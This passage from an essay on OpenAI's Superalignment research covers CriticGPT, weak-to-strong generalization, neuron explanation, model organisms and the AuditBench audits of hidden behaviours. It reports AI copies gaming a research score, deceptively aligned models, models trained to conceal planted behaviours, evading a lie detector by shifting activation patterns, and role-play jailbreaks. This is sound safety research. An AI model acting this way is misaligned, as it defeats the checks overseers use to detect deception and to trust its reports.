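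CriticGPT found many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time.

The experiment also supports Leike's reply to Filan. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without planted bugs, the critics did much worse. People agreed less about which critique was best when they had no known bug to look for, so their rankings were probably less reliable.

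CriticGPT was also useful outside code. The team ran it on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had marked as flawless, and asked people to recheck the answers where it flagged a problem. In 24% of these cases, they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated answers already marked as flawless, without a critique, the figure was only 6%. The comparison slightly favors CriticGPT because people using it rechecked only the answers it had flagged, but finding answers that need rechecking is itself useful.

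CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports. The team did not test whether better critiques lead to a better model, since training a coding model on the improved ratings would have cost too much. They warned that a critic's consistent mistakes could make the ratings worse.

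### From easy problems to hard ones

Even with good assistants, people cannot check everything an AI system does. Leike originally planned to have them check a random sample, so that the tasks they saw would be of the same kind as those they didn't. He did not want to rely on a model behaving well on new kinds of task, because neural networks were not very good at this and nobody understood it well. By 2023 he had begun to ask what would be possible if researchers did understand it. Sutskever had been raising the same question, and Collin Burns was leading a new team at OpenAI to work on it.

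InstructGPT learned to follow instructions almost entirely from English examples, but it could also follow instructions in German, though it sometimes answered in English. ChatGPT learned to refuse to help with crimes, but people could get around this by asking it to play a role. Leike did not know why following instructions carried over to new situations and refusing did not.

Leike hoped that models could learn to be truthful. RLHF can train them to be untruthful, because raters reward false statements that they believe and penalize true ones that they don't. Researchers might instead train a model on questions whose answers they knew for certain, such as "What is 2+2?", and get it to give its best guess on questions they could not answer themselves. They could then ask it directly whether a piece of code had a hidden flaw.

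Leike described two experiments to Wiblin. In the first, researchers count a problem as easy if a small model gets it right, train a large model only on the easy problems, and test it on the hard ones. In the second, they train the large model on all of the small model's answers, including the wrong ones. The small model stands in for people supervising a model smarter than they are. Because the researchers have the correct answers, they can see how much the large model learns to do that the small model couldn't.

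### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published the results of the second experiment that December. They measured what share of the gap between a weak teacher and a strong model the teacher's labels could recover:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

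The students almost always did better than their teachers. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed, raised this to nearly 80%. The method worked worst at predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does in RLHF. There, the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

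Burns and colleagues also tried a small version of Leike's bootstrap, in which each model trains a slightly larger one. This helped a lot on chess puzzles, where using a small model to train a much larger one had worked badly, but only a little on the language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences.

The good results may not hold for future models, for two reasons. The strong models had read a lot of text by people who could already do these tasks, whereas a superintelligence's knowledge may not appear in any human text. A future model may also be much better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's. Some of the strong models were already beginning to imitate the small models' mistakes, and when a strong model was much larger than the model that supervised it, its score often rose and then fell during training.

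*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical limits on how well a strong student model can perform when a weaker teacher trains it. Weak supervision can work well, but the teacher has to be reasonably accurate, its confidence has to be a good guide to when it is right, and the student should not train for so long that it learns the teacher's mistakes.

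By 2026, AI systems were working on the problem themselves. For Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published that April, two human researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. Claude then worked for another five days, a total of 800 hours across all its copies, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did the work, sharing ideas on a forum and checking their scores on a server, but the gains then disappeared in production.

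Leike wanted an automated researcher to do this kind of work, and the copies did it much better than the people had. But the copies had a score to aim for, which most alignment research lacks. They also found ways to raise the score that their developers neither expected nor wanted. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research was moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

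Leike may still be right that evaluating research takes less work than producing it. But AI has made research so easy to produce that keeping up with evaluation can be the harder part. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* described a follow-up in which Claude trained models to do better on several public benchmarks. The paper called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

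## Checking that the system is aligned, and deciding that the problem is solved

Even if training produced an aligned researcher, people would still have to verify that it was aligned. This is difficult because a deceptively aligned model, which only pretends to want to help, looks the same as an aligned one, however long people observe it. Leike separated training from validation for this reason.

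Leike told Wiblin that developers still had some advantages. They can look inside the model, put it through any number of tests, change its internals, erase its memory, and compare its answers in different situations. At the very least, a deceptive model would have to lie very consistently.

How much a passed check proves depends on how often the check would catch a deceptive model. Suppose that p is the chance that a model is deceptive, d is the chance that the check catches it if so, and the check never accuses an honest model. After a pass, the chance that the model is deceptive is

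p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If a model has a 10% chance of being deceptive and the check catches 90% of deceptive models, passing the check reduces that chance to about 1%. If deceptive models always behave well during the check, it catches none of them and the chance stays at 10%. Developers therefore need to know the check's detection rate as well as its result.

### The billion-dollar week

Leike worried more about measuring alignment than about improving it because he thought most of the risk came from uncertainty. He gave Filan the example of a company with a capable new system that is probably aligned, though a few experts are still concerned. Releasing it would earn perhaps a billion dollars a week. The company agrees to wait a week, but the experts' tests are inconclusive and they ask for more time. Each week of delay costs another billion, and the pressure to release it grows.

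Leike said that nobody would release the system if everyone agreed it was not aligned enough. Filan added that waiting could make the world less safe, because the company could be using the system for alignment research in the meantime.

Leike's assumption is most plausible for a system that wants to take over the world. But companies knowingly release models with smaller faults. For example, OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 although people could still trick it into helping with crimes. Even with a precise measurement of how aligned a system was, the company would still have to decide how much misalignment to accept.

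### Explaining every neuron

One way to catch a model that behaves well only under observation is to look inside it. Leike compared this to having a perfect brain scanner, since researchers can record the activity of every neuron in a network and change any value. But they don't understand what they record. People had mostly studied small parts of networks by hand, but evidence of deception could be anywhere, so Leike wanted to examine the whole network in detail, which would require automation.

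Two months before the Superalignment announcement, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published a first attempt. Leike and Sutskever were among the authors. The method has three steps for each neuron:

1. Researchers run text through GPT-2 and record how strongly the neuron activates on each token (a word or part of a word). GPT-4 reads this record and writes a short explanation, such as "words related to Canada".
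2. GPT-4 then sees only the explanation and some further text, and predicts how strongly the neuron will activate on each token.
3. The researchers compare the predictions with the real activations. The score is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

For the sentence "She flew from Toronto to Paris", the explanation "words related to Canada" predicts that the neuron activates only on "Toronto". If it does, the explanation scores 1. If the neuron activates equally on "Toronto" and "Paris", the correlation falls to about 0.63, and "cities" would be a better explanation.

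The team ran the method on all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. OpenAI's summary under the same title reported that just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, or about one neuron in 300. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. In their university course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give an average score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10.

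Scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations, and when a more capable model wrote them. But people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. The method also worked less well on larger models, though Leike hoped to use it on the largest ones.

Leike acknowledged that the explanations were mostly not very good, and he did not think running the method on GPT-4 was worth the expense. He thought single neurons were probably the wrong thing to explain, since concepts and neurons do not match one to one. He also worried about the score, which relied on a model's prediction of how a person would apply the explanation. A team might raise the score without gaining the understanding it wanted.

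Leike's example of a success was a neuron that activated on text about Canada, but the team had found only a correlation. He said that to test it properly, researchers should write new text about Canada and about similar subjects, and see whether the neuron responds only to the Canadian text. They could also edit Canada out of a passage and check that the neuron turns off. Filan recalled earlier work in which neurons seemed to respond to one specific thing in Wikipedia articles but responded to many others elsewhere.

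These tests concern what makes a neuron activate, but researchers also need to know how the neuron affects the model's output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, published in September 2023, tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons on both questions. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts they were said to represent.

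*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) later applied automated explanation to features instead of single neurons. Features are patterns of activity that can involve many neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) still explained single neurons, but used several AI agents to split each explanation into separate concepts and refine them one by one.

### What interpretability could add

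Leike told Filan that interpretability was "neither necessary, nor sufficient" for solving alignment. He thought researchers had a good chance of solving it by studying behaviour alone. Even if they understood networks completely, he had no good explanation of how this would let them align a superintelligence. They might find the parts of a model that produce deception and still not know how to change them safely.

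He nevertheless thought it would be crazy not to try, since any real insight might help. He wanted researchers to study a reward model as large as GPT-4 and discover something new about what it rewarded. That would be useful straight away, because the reward model shapes everything the language model learns from RLHF.

Finding a lie inside a model is harder. Wiblin described a suggestion from the researcher Ajeya Cotra to have a model tell the truth many times and lie many times, then see which parts of the network are active only when it lies. Leike agreed that deception was the kind of concept to look for. But he told Filan that a belief found inside a language model may not be the model's own best guess, because the model has learned to imitate many kinds of people and the belief may belong to one of them.

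Leike said that if the tools found signs of a plot, developers should not simply train the model until the signs went away, because this would probably make the tools useless. For example, a detector might respond to a pattern of activity that goes with lying. Training against the detector rewards any change that removes the pattern, so the model could stop lying or could lie using a different pattern. The detector would not respond in either case, so developers could not use it to tell which had happened.

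### Training a model to deceive

The team used adversarial testing to find out how good its checks were. The researchers trained deceptive models to learn how hard it was for a model to get past scalable oversight, interpretability and the other methods, and so how close ordinary models might be to doing it. They did not intend to repair the deceptive models.

Leike did not think consistent deception was easy. The frightening model is one whose lies stay coherent under any line of questioning, while one that lies only occasionally and admits it when asked is not much of a threat. By training a model to deceive this consistently, the team could see how many hints and how much other help it needed to get past the checks.

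The danger is that researchers might build the thing they are trying to prevent. Leike said the team should give the model a harmless secret goal, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase or running a Python command that does nothing, rather than train it to copy itself out of the lab, since it might become good at that. Success would be easy to measure and would do no damage. He compared this to hiring someone to test a building's security, who has to get past the guards but then only shakes your hand or takes a fake object.

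Wiblin called such a model a "model organism", after the fruit flies and bacteria that biologists study in the laboratory, and the term is now common. Leike liked the term and added that researchers could compare the internals of the deceptive model with those of a normal one.

Mowshowitz thought this was the wrong threat to test for. He argued that the team needed to catch kinds of misalignment it had not trained for, which might appear in unexpected ways and in systems more intelligent than their supervisors. He feared that researchers would pass their own tests and wrongly conclude that it was safe to continue. He was happy with adversarial testing on harmless models, but doubted that anyone would know when they had stopped being harmless.

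His objection limits what the tests can prove, but they are still worth running, because checks that miss a deceptive model the team itself built are clearly not good enough. If the checks catch it, the team has an estimate of d for only that kind of model. A real deceptive model might be much harder to catch, and the team would not know in advance what to look for.

### An audit of 56 models

Later researchers ran such tests on a larger scale. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The training used either example conversations that showed the behaviour or invented documents that described it. The models often revealed their behaviours when asked, so the researchers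 then trained them not to, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could question each model and sometimes had an extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. The team repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

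With conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% by using another AI model to write many different openings for a text, which the audited model then continued without the usual chat format. Tools for examining the model's internals were less effective. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly less successful.

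One of these tools, which pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%. Models steered this way often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

These are modest results for an auditor that had ten guesses and knew there was something to find. Taken at face value, a 58% detection rate means that an audit that found nothing would lower a 10% chance of deception only to about 4.5%, even if the audit never accused an honest model. A stronger auditor might do better. In a 2025 exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found a single model's hidden objective.

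It is also unclear how well planted behaviours represent real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave traces that make a behaviour easier to find than one that developed naturally. Badly made test models may also lead researchers to underrate a tool. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 existing test models with a gentler method, which restored some of the general ability that the original training had damaged. One interpretability tool, which reads likely next words from a model's intermediate computations, tended to improve most on the models that recovered most.

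Interpretability is still more useful as a source of leads than as a test that a model can pass or fail. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic nevertheless gave it a larger role than Leike had in 2023. In his November 2025 post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he argued that checking models' behaviour will probably get harder as they become more capable, but that checking their internals need not. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly during a test, but it may be no better at doing so without thinking about it. He wrote that the misaligned models researchers had found so far were easy cases because they stated their bad reasoning openly, and he saw very good reasons to expect future models to hide their misalignment better.

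### Signs of progress and failure

On Twitter, Yudkowsky asked Leike how the team would tell if it was failing or progressing too slowly. Leike said the team would measure progress on each part of its research, see how well aligning GPT-5 went, and watch how quickly the technology developed. When someone asked whether GPT-5 would need alignment fit for a superintelligence, he said he didn't think so, but that it would be more capable than GPT-4, so how aligned it was would be a sign of progress.

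Mowshowitz called it fatal to measure progress on aligning superintelligence by how well current models are aligned. The project existed because methods that work on current models may fail on much more capable ones. Other methods may work only with a model more capable than GPT-5.

A listener asked Wiblin whether more capable models would be more aligned, since GPT-4 was more aligned than GPT-3.5. Leike said nobody should count on that. He said models did not yet know much about how developers trained them, and the problems would be different once they did. But he thought a team that made no progress on aligning GPT-5 would struggle to argue that it was making progress towards anything harder.

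A failure to align GPT-5 would therefore have revealed more about the difficulty of the whole problem than a success. Suppose that OpenAI had a 95% chance of aligning GPT-5 if the whole problem is easy, and an 80% chance if it is hard. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely would put the chance that the problem is easy at 54% after a success, but at 20% after a failure. OpenAI disbanded the team before it released GPT-5 in August 2025.

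Another of Wiblin's listeners asked about the "first critical try", the first time an alignment failure would be disastrous. The listener wanted to know how the team would verify beforehand that a solution proposed by AI worked all the way to superintelligence and had no accidental or deliberate weaknesses. Leike replied that under the bootstrapping plan, the first system would only have to align its successor.

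Smaller steps give people more chances to notice a mistake, but they do not remove the critical try. At some point a model will be capable of great harm if the checks are wrong about it, and those checks will have been shown to work only on models too weak to do such harm. Hubinger expected the strongest evidence at that point to come from first trying the training method on deliberately misaligned models. If so, the reliability of the checks will depend heavily on how closely those models resemble ones that become misaligned unintentionally.

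### Who has to be convinced

OpenAI wrote in a footnote to the announcement that solving the problem included providing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. Leike explained to Filan that it is easy to convince yourself of things you have an incentive to believe. He hoped the team's methods would be useful in audits of AI systems, but said the auditors had to be independent of the company, which his team was not.

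This standard is demanding, and sensible for a company judging its own work. But OpenAI did not say how many experts had to agree, or which ones. In Leike's billion-dollar scenario, most people think the system is fine and a few experts disagree. If OpenAI needs those few to agree, they can block a release indefinitely, but if it doesn't, it can go ahead in just the situation Leike wanted to avoid. His solution was to make the measurements so good that reasonable experts would stop disagreeing.

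Filan asked what would happen if, after four years, AI was capable enough to do alignment research but the team had not worked out how to align it. Leike said they would have to tell the public that they had missed their goal. Their next step would depend on the state of the world, and on whether they could get more time or needed a different approach. He accepted that this was "a pretty high-level answer". He added that a failure would still be useful evidence of how hard the problem was, since experts disagreed so much about its difficulty.

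Leike told Wiblin that if capabilities were far ahead of alignment, that would be the time to argue that "we should all chill out". The leading AI companies would have to get together and perhaps put more resources into alignment or slow down their work on capabilities. To make that case, his team would need to show everything it had tried, in enough detail for others to reach the same conclusion.

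That would give the team evidence but no power to stop anyone. Leike said the decision should not be his and governments would have to be involved, perhaps through an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Within OpenAI, the nonprofit board had the final say and could block a release even when there was a commercial reason for it. Altman's quick return after the board dismissed him in November 2023 suggests that it had less control over the company in practice than it did formally.
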